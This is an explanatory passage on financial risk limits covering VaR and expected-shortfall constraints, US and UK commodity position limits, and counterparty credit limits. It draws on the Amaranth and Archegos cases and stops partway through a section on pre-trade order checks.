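In the cases that Basak and Shapiro tabulated, the VaR limit raised losses in the worst states modestly, to between 101% and 110% of the unconstrained investor's. They proposed limiting the expected loss below the floor instead, which leads the investor to partly insure the worst states. In many realistic cases, losses in those states were two to ten times as large under the VaR limit as under this alternative. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* found the problem milder when prices can jump, because the investor then moves towards insuring every state.

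### Checking the limit continuously

A bank usually measures a trader's VaR at least daily, not once at the end of the year. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, argued that this reverses the result. In their model, the firm keeps re-evaluating VaR as the investor trades, and her exposure and probability of an extreme loss are always lower than those of an unconstrained investor. They also showed that a limit on the average loss in the tail is interchangeable with a VaR limit in this setting.

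Suppose a share's daily returns are normal with a standard deviation of 1.5%. The one-day 99% VaR of a holding is then 2.33 × 1.5%, or 3.5% of its value, and its expected shortfall is 4%. A VaR limit of $3.5 million and an expected-shortfall limit of $4 million therefore both cap the holding at $100 million. The investor in Basak and Shapiro's model needs a plan that leaves her with $90 million in one state and $40 million in a slightly worse one. If the market were near the boundary between those states shortly before the final date, she would need a very large shareholding to carry out the plan, which the cap prevents.

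Basak and Shapiro had reported, without giving details, that their plan keeps its structure when the firm applies the limit repeatedly. The two results may be compatible if the investor can trade freely between checks. More frequent checks seem to help. A thesis, *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits*, found that adding one intermediate check made portfolio managers less inclined to take extreme risks.

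### Traders who do not bear the losses

Risk aversion is a poor assumption for someone who shares in the profits but not the losses. A trader who bankrupts her employer loses her job and perhaps her reputation, and a loss ten times as large would leave her little worse off. Bank shareholders are in a similar position because limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. This protection makes large gambles rational for the person who has it.

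Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied such traders. They used an S-shaped utility function, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had proposed to describe how people treat gains and losses. A typical example is

u(x) = x^γ for gains, and u(x) = −λ(−x)^γ for losses

with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is ½, a loss four times as large feels only twice as bad. This gives the trader a taste for rare disasters. Take λ as 1 and compare a 0.5% chance of losing $200 with a 0.005% chance of losing $20,000. Both have an expected loss of $1, but the trader's expected disutility is 0.071 for the first and 0.007 for the second. By making the loss rarer and larger in proportion, she can bring that figure as close to zero as she likes.

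The trader can use the same method to get around an expected-shortfall limit. Suppose she insures an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000, gaining $1 if it does not happen and losing $999 if it does. Within the worst 1% of cases, she loses $999 one time in a thousand and gains $1 the rest of the time, so her expected shortfall, the average loss across those cases, is zero. It is still zero if she sells a million copies of the contract, but she can then lose $999 million.

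Armstrong and Brigo proved that, under certain market assumptions, such a trader can reach the same maximum expected utility with a VaR or expected-shortfall limit as without one. They assumed that she can buy or sell any quantity of any payoff at a fixed price without transaction costs, and that the price of insurance against an event, relative to the event's probability, rises without bound for the worst events.

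The second assumption matters because somebody has to buy the insurance. The buyer in the last example pays $1 for a 1-in-100,000 chance of receiving $1,000, which is 100 times the expected payout of one cent. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, showed that in a market where every payoff is for sale, a limit on the average of the worst 1% of losses fails if and only if some event costs at least 100 times its expected payout to insure. For the worst 2.5%, the multiple is 40. A 99% VaR limit fails much more easily, because any positive price is enough if the event's probability is below 1%.

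In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, events above the threshold exist whenever the expected return on shares differs from the interest rate. But these events can be extremely unlikely. Suppose shares have a Sharpe ratio (expected return above the interest rate, divided by volatility) of 0.4. Over one year, the price of insurance reaches 100 times the expected payout only for a fall of more than 11 standard deviations. In the model, such a fall has a probability below 1 in 10³⁰, so nobody could build a business on insuring against it.

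Expected shortfall limits looked less effective when tested on actual option prices. Armstrong and Brigo took bid and ask quotes for options on the S&P 500 share index on five days in February 2014. They searched for portfolios that cost nothing, had an expected shortfall of zero or less, and could make a profit. A trader could scale up such a portfolio without using any of her limit. The search required a probability model for the index. With each of the two models they tried, they found such portfolios on all five days for a limit on the worst 0.4% of losses, and therefore also for limits on the worst 1% and 2.5%.

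One of the models had been fitted to the option prices, so those portfolios had to rely on small differences between the model's prices and the quotes. A trader who optimises against a limit will look for such errors. But the test assumed that she could trade any quantity at the quoted prices, which no real market allows.

Continuous checking restrains this kind of trader only if she cannot trade options. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, found that when a trader is restricted to shares and cash, the limit again caps her position. She tends to hold the maximum when she is losing, so the level of the cap still matters. In one of their examples, trading made a risk-averse manager worse off once the expected-shortfall limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital.

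If the trader can also buy and sell options, the limit fails again. She can choose an option position that comfortably meets the expected-shortfall limit but carries a small chance of a huge loss. If the market moves and the position nears the limit, she replaces it with another that is comfortably within it. A trader who could use only shares would have to build an enormous shareholding after prices had moved against her to reproduce those payoffs, which the cap forbids.

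### A limit based on the risk manager's utility

The underlying flaw, according to Armstrong and Brigo, is positive homogeneity: because measured risk grows in proportion to size, a position with no measured risk has none at any size. Their alternative is to limit the trader by the risk manager's own dislike of losses. The manager's utility is zero for gains and

u_R(x) = −(−x)^γ for losses, with γ above 1

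and the trader must keep its expected value above a set level. If γ is 2, this amounts to a limit on the expected squared loss. For the two gambles with an expected loss of $1, the expected squared loss is 200 for the first and 20,000 for the second. The manager's measure therefore rises as the loss becomes rarer and larger, while the trader's disutility falls.

Doubling a position quadruples its expected squared loss, so a limit on expected squared loss eventually stops the growth of any position that can lose money. A trade that loses $999 with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has an expected squared loss of about 10. A limit of 10 million would stop the trader at about 1,000 copies of that trade, with a possible loss of $999,000. Armstrong and Brigo proved that in a market with a finite number of instruments and no trading costs, this kind of limit fails only if the market offers a trade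 that costs nothing, can make money and cannot lose any.

The method still depends on the manager's estimate of the probabilities. If the manager estimates the event's probability at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, the same limit allows 10,000 copies and a loss of about $10 million. The manager must also choose γ and the level of the limit, and both are harder to explain to a trading desk than a sum of money.

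### What the models leave out

These results describe what an optimising trader could do in models where she has unusual freedom. Armstrong and Brigo concede that a market in which every payoff is for sale is an idealisation, and that outcomes that are infinitely bad in their theory would be only very bad in practice. In a real market, a trader who tries to sell a million copies of the same insurance will push its price down and may run out of buyers. She may also have to deposit margin (collateral against future losses), so her cash limits how much she can sell.

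The models also assume that the probabilities are known. In practice they are uncertain, which can weaken a limit. If a firm estimates expected shortfall from 500 days of data, there is an 8% chance that an event with a daily probability of 0.5% is missing from the data. For an event with a daily probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99.5%. If the event is missing, the firm would record the insurance trade as a certain profit.

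Even a trader who isn't seeking disastrous risks can go wrong in this way. In *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008) showed what happens when one asset beats the others throughout a sample. Buying that asset and selling another short looks like a certain gain, and a larger position looks safer still, so the measured risk of the best portfolio falls to minus infinity. This can happen by chance even in large samples.

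Armstrong and colleagues suggest that stress limits, which don't require probabilities, may suit option traders better than VaR or expected shortfall. But a trader who knows that the firm tests for market falls of 20% and 40% can sell any amount of insurance that pays out only for falls between 25% and 35%, and her loss in both tests will be zero.

A notional cap closes that gap. Suppose the firm caps the total payout she can promise at $20.1 million. She can sell 100,000 copies of the trade that pays out $201 and earn at most $100,000. If she switches to the trade that pays out $1,000 on a rarer event, she can sell only 20,100 copies and earn at most $20,100. Her possible loss is about $20 million either way, so she gains nothing under this cap by making the disaster rarer and larger.

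## Position limits across accounts and exchanges

Regulators and exchanges set position limits to stop any one trader from controlling the price, so a position can be too big for the market even if it is safe for the firm that holds it. A fund that is long 50,000 contracts for one month and short 50,000 for the next may have little at risk by its own measures, yet hold such a large share of the contracts in both months that its trades move prices.

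The danger is greatest just before delivery. If the warehouses that serve a corn futures contract hold enough corn to settle 4,800 contracts, a trader who is long 6,000 can demand more corn than they have. The people who sold to her cannot all deliver, so some will have to pay whatever she asks to get out of their contracts.

### The federal limits

In the United States, a rule the CFTC adopted in 2020 limits positions in 25 futures contracts on physical commodities. Nine are farm contracts, such as corn and wheat, that have had federal limits for decades. The rule added sixteen more, including coffee, gold, crude oil and natural gas.

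The CFTC sets each limit for the delivery month, which it calls the spot month, at or below 25% of the estimated deliverable supply. The limit for corn is 1,200 contracts, which would be 25% of a supply of 4,800 contracts. Some limits tighten as the contract nears its end. The limit for crude oil falls from 6,000 contracts to 5,000 and then 4,000 over the last three days.

Outside the delivery month, only the nine older farm contracts have federal limits. The CFTC generally derives these from open interest (OI), the number of contracts outstanding:

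Limit = 10% of the first 50,000 contracts + 2.5% of the rest

If open interest is 450,000, the limit is 5,000 + 10,000 = 15,000 contracts, or 3.3% of the market. In a market of 50,000 contracts, one trader could hold 10%. The limit for corn is 57,800 contracts, which by this formula implies open interest of about 2.2 million.

Position limits forbid holding too large a position, but they don't necessarily block the trade that creates it. CME Group's *Position Limits and Accountability Levels* (2025), a notice from the largest US futures exchange operator, explains that unfilled orders do not count towards a limit, but that a trader who exceeds one even briefly during the day has broken the rules, whether or not they meant to. Penalties come afterwards, and FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026) lists recent examples. In 2024 the CFTC fined a swap dealer $1.5 million for holding too many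 natural gas contracts in the spring of 2023, and faulted it for lacking its own adequate early-warning system. In February 2025, CME fined an asset manager $20,000 for a breach during the day and made it give up $78,350 in profits.

### Which positions count together

The corn limit would be useless if it applied to each account separately. The trader could set up five companies and have each buy 1,200 contracts. Every company would be within the limit, but she would hold 6,000 contracts in total.

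The CFTC therefore requires a trader to aggregate the positions in all accounts whose trading she controls or in which she owns 10% or more. CME Group also treats people who act together as one person, even if their agreement is unspoken.

A parent company may leave a subsidiary's positions out of its own total if the two trade independently. According to FIA, the two companies must use separately developed trading systems, keep their trading decisions from each other and share no staff who control trading. The rule also requires firms to notify the CFTC before relying on this exemption. But since 2017, CFTC staff have promised not to enforce parts of the aggregation rule, and in July 2025 they extended that promise until the Commission rewrites the rule. Firms now give notice only when the CFTC or an exchange asks. The CFTC's *Agency Information Collection Activities Under OMB Review* (2026)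 confirms that firms are not submitting the reports, so the regulator is not routinely told when a firm starts counting its subsidiaries separately.

The staff have also relaxed a requirement to aggregate accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", which could matter for many copies of one AI system. The requirement now applies only to someone who wilfully uses such accounts to get around a limit, and wilfulness is harder to prove than account ownership.

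Position limits also require rules on which positions a trader may net against each other. Some contracts end in delivery of the commodity, and others in a cash payment based on its price. In the delivery month, a trader may net long and short positions within each group but not between them. Otherwise she could be long 6,000 contracts for delivery and short 4,800 cash-settled ones, report a net position of 1,200, and still squeeze the market. In other months, when nobody is about to deliver, the CFTC lets traders in the nine farm contracts net the two groups against each other.

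The limits also cover linked contracts, so that a trader cannot avoid them by buying a different contract with the same price. Options count by delta, as in SEBI's limits on index options. Swaps, which are contracts to exchange payments, count if they are "economically equivalent" to a futures contract that the limits cover. The CFTC defines this narrowly, as having identical material terms, which has led to a dispute over the many swaps that pay cash based on the price of a future that ends in delivery. FIA reports that many in the industry believe these swaps fall outside the limits because they settle differently. In 2022, a CFTC official informally disagreed, arguing that such a swap can be equivalent to a cash-settled future that tracks the same price. FIA and another trade association asked the Commission to rule on the question that December, but it never did, so firms have had to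 decide for themselves which swaps to count.

A firm that deals in the commodity itself may need a position above the limit. Suppose a grain merchant has enough corn in store to settle 3,000 contracts. If it sells 3,000 futures and the price rises, it loses money on the futures, but its corn gains about as much in value. The CFTC exempts such a position as a genuine hedge if it stands in for a purchase or sale of the physical commodity, makes economic sense as a way to reduce price risk, and arises from a possible change in the value of something the firm owns or owes, or expects to own or owe. Banks used to get exemptions for hedging purely financial risks, but the rule ended most of these in 2023. A merchant with a sudden need can exceed the limit first and apply for an exemption within five business days.

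### Levels that trigger questions

For energy, metals and the newer farm contracts, federal rules let exchanges choose between position limits and accountability levels in months other than the spot month. The CFTC (1999) wrote this option into its rules for markets with high trading volumes, which are presumably harder for one trader to dominate.

An accountability level is a soft limit. A trader may exceed it without breaking any rule, but the exchange can then ask about the size and purpose of the position and order the trader to stop adding to it or to reduce it. This lets the exchange treat a harmless large position differently from a dangerous one, but it also makes the outcome depend on the judgement of officials, who can act only on the information they have.

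### Amaranth moves its position to another exchange

Amaranth Advisors was a hedge fund with about $8 billion that bet heavily on natural gas in 2006. It bought gas for delivery in winter and sold gas for delivery in other months, expecting the difference in price to grow. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007) reconstructed Amaranth's trading from the records of two exchanges, NYMEX and ICE. ICE's contracts were swaps, but traders used them for the same purposes as NYMEX futures, and the prices were nearly identical.

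NYMEX had a limit of 1,000 contracts for the last three days of trading and an accountability level of 12,000 for any one month. Amaranth had an exemption that raised its limit to 2,500. It held 3,646 contracts in February and got a warning letter, then another in May. When Amaranth exceeded accountability levels, NYMEX repeatedly raised them. On June 1, an official recommended a level of 40,000 for any one month.

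Later that month, NYMEX calculated that Amaranth held 46% of the outstanding futures for August. With options and swaps on NYMEX included, its share was only 22%, and the exchange took no action. CME Group, which now runs NYMEX, checks both futures alone and the combined figure, and exceeding the level on either triggers a review.

A calculation of this sort could not include Amaranth's swaps on ICE, because NYMEX had no routine access to data on them. ICE also had no position limits, because a law passed in 2000 had exempted electronic energy exchanges from most federal oversight. In April, Amaranth's chief energy trader, Brian Hunter, wrote to another trader that it was "nice" that ICE had no limits at expiry.

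On August 8, NYMEX told Amaranth to reduce its September position, which was about 45% of the outstanding futures. Amaranth did so partly by buying back September contracts and selling October ones. The next day, NYMEX objected that the October position was also too large. Amaranth replied that it was "almost net-flat insofar as risk". That might have reassured its own risk managers, but NYMEX was worried about Amaranth's share of the market. By August 11, the fund had cut its September futures to 29% of the total, and NYMEX was satisfied.

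Amaranth had meanwhile sold the corresponding swaps on ICE. The Subcommittee found that its overall position did not shrink, and soon grew.

| Date in 2006 | Exchanges counted | September contracts | October contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 24 | NYMEX and ICE | 70,953 short | 2,255 long |
| August 7 | NYMEX futures only | 53,979 short | 47,995 short |
| August 10 | NYMEX futures only | 24,277 short | 63,994 short |
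| August 21 | NYMEX and ICE | 56,423 short | 113,451 short |
| August 28 | NYMEX and ICE | 96,403 short | 82,164 short |

On August 29, the last trading day for September gas, NYMEX asked Amaranth not to trade heavily in the final half hour. Amaranth stopped at about 1:15 p.m. Another hedge fund, Centaurus, kept buying, mostly on ICE, and the price rose by about 60 cents in the last hour. A one-cent move changes the value of 100,000 contracts by $10 million. Amaranth lost nearly $600 million that day.

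Amaranth then had to post more collateral, over $3 billion by September 8, and could no longer afford the purchases that had been supporting prices. The gap between the prices of gas for March and April 2007, one of its main bets, fell from $2.49 on August 25 to 58 cents on September 21. It sold its energy positions to JPMorgan Chase and another hedge fund, Citadel, and liquidated the rest of the fund.

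### The law after Amaranth

The Subcommittee recommended that Congress end the exemption for electronic exchanges and that the CFTC monitor positions on NYMEX and ICE together. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, extended federal position limits to swaps that are economically equivalent to futures. The CFTC issued a rule in 2011, but a federal court struck down most of it the following year. The CFTC proposed new rules in 2013 and 2016 but did not adopt them. Its 2020 rule applied federal limits to natural gas futures from January 2022 and to equivalent swaps from January 2023, more than sixteen years after Amaranth collapsed.

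Most of these limits apply to a trader's total across all exchanges and private swaps. Natural gas, which Amaranth traded, is the exception. A trader may hold 2,000 cash-settled contracts in the delivery month on each exchange that lists them, plus 2,000 in private swaps. Three exchanges listed them when the rule came out, which allowed 8,000 in total. The trader may also hold 2,000 contracts for physical delivery. A trader who holds no contracts for physical delivery may instead hold 10,000 cash-settled contracts on each exchange and 10,000 in swaps, or 40,000 in total.

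Amaranth's 96,403 September contracts on August 28 would have been far over even this higher limit. To qualify for it, a trader on NYMEX must also disclose all positions related to the same gas, including those held elsewhere, so the exchange would have seen the swaps on ICE. But the federal limits for gas apply only at the end of a contract's life. Amaranth's October position in mid-August and its bets on the following winter would still have been subject only to whatever limits or accountability levels each exchange had set.

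### Do position limits make markets work better?

The Amaranth case is good evidence that a dominant trader can move prices. The Subcommittee found that the price gap between March and April gas jumped on days when Amaranth bought heavily, while supply and demand changed little. Traders told its investigators that prices that summer made no sense, and the gap collapsed when Amaranth failed. The size of the effect is less certain. Traders also feared hurricanes like those of the previous year, and that fear would have widened the gap even without Amaranth. The Subcommittee conceded that it could not tell how far Amaranth's selling had lowered the price of September gas, because the price of physical gas was falling too.

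No limit applied to the combined position, so the case cannot show whether one would have prevented the distortion. Some observers thought none was needed, since a reckless fund had failed without harming the market as a whole. The Subcommittee answered that utilities had bought gas for the winter at inflated prices and passed much of the cost on to households.

Position limits may also do harm by reducing liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price. A farmer who sells futures before the harvest needs a buyer, often a speculator, and may have to accept a lower price if the largest speculators have reached their limits. This is a reasonable worry, especially for contracts far from delivery, which few people trade. But a dominant speculator can also reduce liquidity. Smaller traders told the Subcommittee's investigators that they had been reluctant to bet against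 Amaranth even when they thought its prices were wrong, because it had shown that it could push prices further. Some companies found that the price swings made hedging harder and more expensive.

The United Kingdom has tried to reduce the harm to liquidity by narrowing its position limits, which used to cover all commodity derivatives. Rules effective July 6, 2026 restrict them to 14 contracts that the regulator considers critical, along with related ones. Firms that provide liquidity can apply for exemptions up to a ceiling. Trading venues set the limits under the regulator's supervision. *EU lags UK on commodity position limits* (Tunstead, 2026) reported that the German energy company RWE wanted the European Union to let venues set limits too. A venue that sets its own limits could be as poorly informed as NYMEX was in 2006, but the British rules allow it to ask traders about positions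 they hold outside the exchange.

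## Credit limits and margin

NYMEX could misjudge Amaranth's position without losing money itself, but a lender that misjudges a customer bears the loss if the customer doesn't repay. On a plain loan, the amount at risk is the sum lent. On many financial contracts, it depends on future prices, and either side may end up owing the other.

Suppose a hedge fund wants to bet on $100 million of shares without buying them. It signs a total return swap with a bank. The bank will pay the fund any rise in the value of the shares, and the fund will pay the bank interest plus any fall. The bank usually buys the shares to offset its gains and losses on the swap. As long as the fund pays, the bank neither gains nor loses when the share price moves. But if the shares fall by $15 million and the fund cannot pay, the bank loses $15 million on shares it bought only to hedge the swap.

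### Current and potential future exposure

The bank's current exposure is what it would lose if the fund defaulted today and the bank recovered nothing. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* defines it as

Current exposure = max(V, 0)

where V is the value of the swap to the bank. If the shares have fallen by $3 million and the fund has not yet paid, the exposure is $3 million. If they have risen, the bank owes the fund money and has no exposure.

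A new swap is worth about zero, so a limit on current exposure alone would let the bank sign swaps of any size. Banks therefore also limit potential future exposure (PFE), a high quantile, typically 95% or 99%, of what the counterparty may owe at a future date. The date depends on how long the bank would need to declare a default and sell its shares after the counterparty stopped paying.

Suppose that takes ten trading days, and that the shares' daily returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2%. Over ten days the standard deviation is 2% × √10, or 6.3%. The 95% PFE is then 1.645 × 6.3% × $100 million, or $10.4 million, and the 99% PFE is $14.7 million. If the holding is so large that selling it would take 21 days, the 95% PFE rises to $15.1 million.

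This calculation treats the fund's default as unrelated to the share price. But a fund that has put most of its money into the same shares is most likely to fail just after they have fallen sharply. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. Because of it, losses in an actual default can be much larger than the PFE.

### Margin

Banks reduce their exposure by taking margin, which they can keep if the counterparty doesn't pay. Variation margin covers price changes that have already happened. If the shares fall by $3 million, the fund gives the bank $3 million, and if they rise by that amount, the bank gives the fund $3 million. Initial margin is a deposit against price changes that may happen after the fund stops paying. With an initial margin of $20 million, the ten-day PFE in the example is zero at both 95% and 99%. With $7.5 million, it is $2.9 million at 95% and $7.2 million at 99%.

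Initial margin can be static or dynamic. Suppose the shares rise by 50%, to $150 million. The bank pays the fund $50 million in variation margin. A static deposit stays at $20 million, which is now only 13% of the position. Under dynamic margining, the fund would have to raise the deposit to $30 million, and perhaps further if the position had become harder to sell. A static deposit leaves the bank less protected as the shares rise, and the fund can spend its gains on more of the same shares.

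The contract may also let the bank demand more initial margin or end the swap. The bank needs such powers to enforce a limit on potential future exposure (PFE). A broker can refuse new trades by testing each order against a credit threshold, but refusing new trades does not shrink a position that has grown without them.

### A cap tied to the lender's capital

A bank can raise or waive the limits it sets for its own clients, but not the cap in the Basel Committee's *Large exposures* standard. Under that cap, a bank's exposure to one counterparty must never exceed 25% of its Tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. A bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital can therefore have at most $10 billion at risk on one client. The cap is 15% when both parties are banks that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Banks must tell their supervisor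 about any exposure of 10% or more. They must also report any breach of the cap immediately and correct it quickly.

The Committee issued the standard in 2014 and it came into force in 2019, according to the Financial Stability Institute's summary, *Large exposures standard* (2022). The standard fills a gap in the ordinary capital rules, which assume that a bank has spread its lending over infinitely many tiny borrowers.

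Like the CFTC's position limits, the cap requires aggregation. A bank must treat two companies as one if either controls the other or if the failure of one would probably cause the other to fail. A supplier that gets half its income from one customer may therefore count as one company with that customer, even if they have different owners. Governments are exempt.

For derivatives, the cap applies to an estimate of what the client could owe, not to the notional value. The standard formula, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), is

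Exposure = 1.4 × (replacement cost + PFE)

with the PFE also set by a regulatory formula. If that gives $10 million for the $100 million swap when it is new, the exposure is $14 million. The cap is meant to keep the bank solvent, and it leaves room for very large losses. A bank with $22 billion of Tier 1 capital could lose $5.5 billion on one client without ever breaching it.

### Clearing houses

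For futures and some swaps, a clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. It then bears the risk that one side won't pay, instead of the traders, so it collects initial margin from its members, and variation margin at least daily. It can also cap a member's positions or charge extra margin on large ones.

Members also contribute to a default fund, which covers losses beyond a failed member's margin. Suppose a member fails after posting $100 million in margin and contributing $20 million to the fund, and closing out its positions costs $150 million. The clearing house would typically use the member's margin first and then its contribution. The remaining $30 million would fall on the clearing house's own capital and then on the other members' contributions. Members therefore have a reason to want strict margins for everyone, while banks competing for a hedge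 fund's business are tempted to offer lenient ones.

A clearing house can see all of a member's positions in the contracts it clears. No institution could see all of Archegos Capital Management's positions, because the firm held its largest bets in private swaps with several banks.

### How Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on Archegos

Archegos concentrated the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang, in the shares of a few companies. Its failure in March 2021 cost Credit Suisse about $5.5 billion. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for the bank's board, describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

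Until 2019, Archegos posted initial margin averaging 20% on its swaps, which never breached its PFE limit. That year it asked for better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the rate to 7.5%. The cut had some logic, because Archegos's swaps were mostly short and the shares in its separate brokerage account were long, so gains on one would partly offset losses on the other. Archegos also agreed to pay a higher margin rate on any holding that exceeded two days' trading volume in the share, and the bank soon gained the right to demand more margin at its discretion, but it never used either power.

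In 2020, Archegos switched to long swaps, which removed the offset but left the low margin rate in place. The swaps typically ran for two years with static margin, so as share prices rose, the margin fell as a percentage of the position's value. By September 2020 it averaged 5.9%.

Credit Suisse set limits on its potential future exposure to Archegos, measured at the 95% level, and on the loss it would face after margin in a stress scenario. Archegos was far above both limits for most of the following year.

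| Date | Measure | Limit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 10, 2020 | PFE | $20 million | $203 million |
| July 22, 2020 | Stress loss, severe crash | $250 million | $828 million |
| August 24, 2020 | PFE | $20 million | $528 million |
| September 29, 2020 | Stress loss, "bad week" | $250 million | $395 million |
| February 4, 2021 | Stress loss, "bad week" | $250 million | $595 million |
| February 17, 2021 | PFE | $50 million | $550 million |
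| March 5, 2021 | PFE | $50 million | $0.2 million |

According to the bank's records, the PFE breach lasted 169 days. The stress breach lasted from July 2020 until the default, with hardly a week's break.

Much of the bank's response changed the measure or the limit. In September 2020 it replaced the severe scenario, a 30% fall in developed markets, with a "bad week" in which they fell by 20%. It encouraged Archegos to short share indices, which lowered the stress loss because the scenarios moved all shares in a market by the same percentage. But an index is a poor hedge for a few huge holdings that can fall on their own. In February 2021 the bank downgraded Archegos's credit rating and at the same time raised its PFE limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the guideline for the new rating was $10 million. It also doubled the stress limit.

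That month, the bank's software team calculated that dynamic margining, on the terms Archegos already accepted for its brokerage account, would require another $3 billion. The head of the business's own risk unit instead asked for a milder version, which would have required about $1.3 billion, and Archegos put off discussing it. Archegos did agree to add $500 million to its initial margin, mostly from money it already had at the bank. Then, between March 11 and 19, it withdrew $2.4 billion of variation margin. Archegos's gains entitled it to the money, so the bank had no right to refuse, but the bank could have demanded more initial margin at three days' notice.

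Archegos's largest holding, ViacomCBS, began to fall on March 22, and Tencent Music fell by about 20% on March 24. The next day Archegos could not pay the $2.8 billion that Credit Suisse demanded. It told its banks that it had $120 billion of positions, long and short combined, and $9 billion to $10 billion of equity left. Credit Suisse declared a default on March 26 and needed almost four weeks to sell 97% of the position.

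Several people could have stopped this earlier. The traders never checked the PFE limit before a trade and left credit risk to the business's risk unit, whose head used to manage sales to Archegos. The independent credit department set the limits, and its analyst repeatedly raised concerns, but his superiors did not insist on a deadline. A committee of senior executives, formed after another hedge fund's default cost the bank $214 million in 2020, discussed Archegos twice. At the second meeting, on March 8, it decided to ask for $250 million if the talks on dynamic margining stalled, but the bank never collected even that. Neither of the business's two heads thought he was responsible for American swap clients. The business was also afraid of losing Archegos, which had brought in about $16 million of revenue in 2020.

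### Measurement, enforcement and total exposure

The measurements were accurate enough to warn the bank but badly understated the possible loss. The highest stress loss in January 2021 was $1.46 billion, about a quarter of what the bank eventually lost, although the position grew after that. PFE was a worse measure. The bank had changed its PFE model in January 2020, and staff distrusted the new figures so much that they tended to discount breaches. The last row of the table partly supports their distrust, since three weeks before the default the model put the exposure at almost nothing.

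Enforcement failed more completely. A trade that would take Archegos over its PFE limit officially needed the credit department's approval, but nothing in the trading process blocked such a trade. The problem went beyond Archegos. In October 2020, the bank's auditors found 180 open breaches caused by new trading or collateral movements, with an average age of 47 days, and 824 caused by market moves, with an average age of 100 days. After the default, the bank moved 195 clients to dynamic margining in 90 days, so technology did not explain the delay. Paul, Weiss found no fraud by the bank's employees, so the failure was not due to a trader hiding positions from the people who set the limits.

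If Credit Suisse had held the extra $3 billion and nothing else had changed, it would have lost about $2.5 billion. Archegos might instead have moved its business elsewhere or failed sooner, but either would probably have cost the bank less.

No lender could see Archegos's total exposure. Public reporting rules did not cover its swaps, and as a family office it was exempt from many of the disclosures that hedge funds make. Credit Suisse held less than a quarter of the $120 billion total. Archegos had told the bank that its share was "indicative" of the rest, and in February 2021 two analysts warned that all the banks might try to sell the same shares at once. But when the credit department asked for specifics, Archegos refused.

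This blind spot made the losses worse, but it cannot explain why they differed so much between banks. Nomura lost about $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million, while Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo reported immaterial losses. According to Archegos, Credit Suisse was the only one of its banks that neither margined its swaps dynamically nor margined them together with its shares. That fits with Credit Suisse losing the most, but Nomura's loss suggests that better margining was not always enough to prevent a large loss. How quickly each bank sold its shares probably mattered too.

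### What changed afterwards

Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reported that the bank dismissed nine executives and took back about $70 million in pay. Credit Suisse set minimum margins and capped the gross notional value of clients' positions, a measure that clients cannot lower by shorting indexes. It also began introducing a rule that sends breaches of potential future exposure (PFE) limits above $10 million to the executive board if they are not fixed within five days. British and American regulators carried out their own investigations and, according to *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, were just as critical of how the bank had run the business.

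In December 2024 the Basel Committee replaced its 1999 guidance on lending to hedge funds and similar clients. The replacement, *Final guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024), calls for thorough checks on clients throughout the relationship, a strategy for margin and other protections, several complementary measures of exposure, and stronger governance. The Committee included the guidance in a consolidated set in January 2026.

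The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) addresses several of the failures at Credit Suisse. It warns that competition can drive banks into a "race to the bottom" on margin, and that a contractual right to close out a client's trades does not replace managing the risk. It also says that the riskier the client and the larger the exposure, the more a bank should know about the client, and that a client that won't provide enough information should face tighter limits, higher margin or refusal.

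In October 2025 the Committee also amended its capital rules on hedging counterparty credit risk, according to the BIS. Credit Suisse held about $43 million of credit protection on Archegos, but hedges of this kind would have needed to be far larger to help.

Under the 2026 guidelines, each bank still has to find out for itself about a client's positions elsewhere, largely by asking the client, and should verify the answers where practicable. A bank following the guidelines would have had grounds to cut Archegos's limits when the client refused to describe its other holdings, but the bank might have lost the business to a less demanding competitor.

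## Checks applied to each order before it reaches the market

Credit Suisse relied on its staff to stop trades that would take Archegos over its limit. People have even less time to step in when trading is on an exchange, because a program can send thousands of orders before anyone reads a report. American and European rules therefore require firms to check orders automatically before sending them to an exchange.

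### One order's path

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 2,000 shares at up to $50 each, and the shares are trading at about that price. The broker's system might apply five checks:

- Price band: refuse a buy order priced more than 5% above the market, here above $52.50.
- Maximum size and value: refuse an order for more than 10,000 shares or $400,000. This one is for 2,000 shares and $100,000.
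- Duplicates: refuse an order that matches another from the same customer in the last second.
- Message rate: refuse new orders from a customer who has sent more than 100 messages in the last second, counting changes and cancellations.
- Credit: refuse an order that would take the customer over a $1 million limit. The customer has used $850,000, so this order brings the total to $950,000.

The order passes all five checks. If the customer sent the same order again an hour later, it would pass the first four and fail the credit check, because the total would reach $1.05 million.

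Each check catches errors that the others miss. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000 and the mistaken one is for only 2 shares, so only the price check would stop it. But that check can't test a market order, which is an instruction to trade at the best available price and so doesn't specify one.

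Duplicate orders are harder to judge, because two identical orders may come from a faulty program or from a customer who wants to buy twice. Brokers raised this problem when the SEC proposed its rule, and the SEC let them base the test on each customer's usual trading.

### Who has to run the checks

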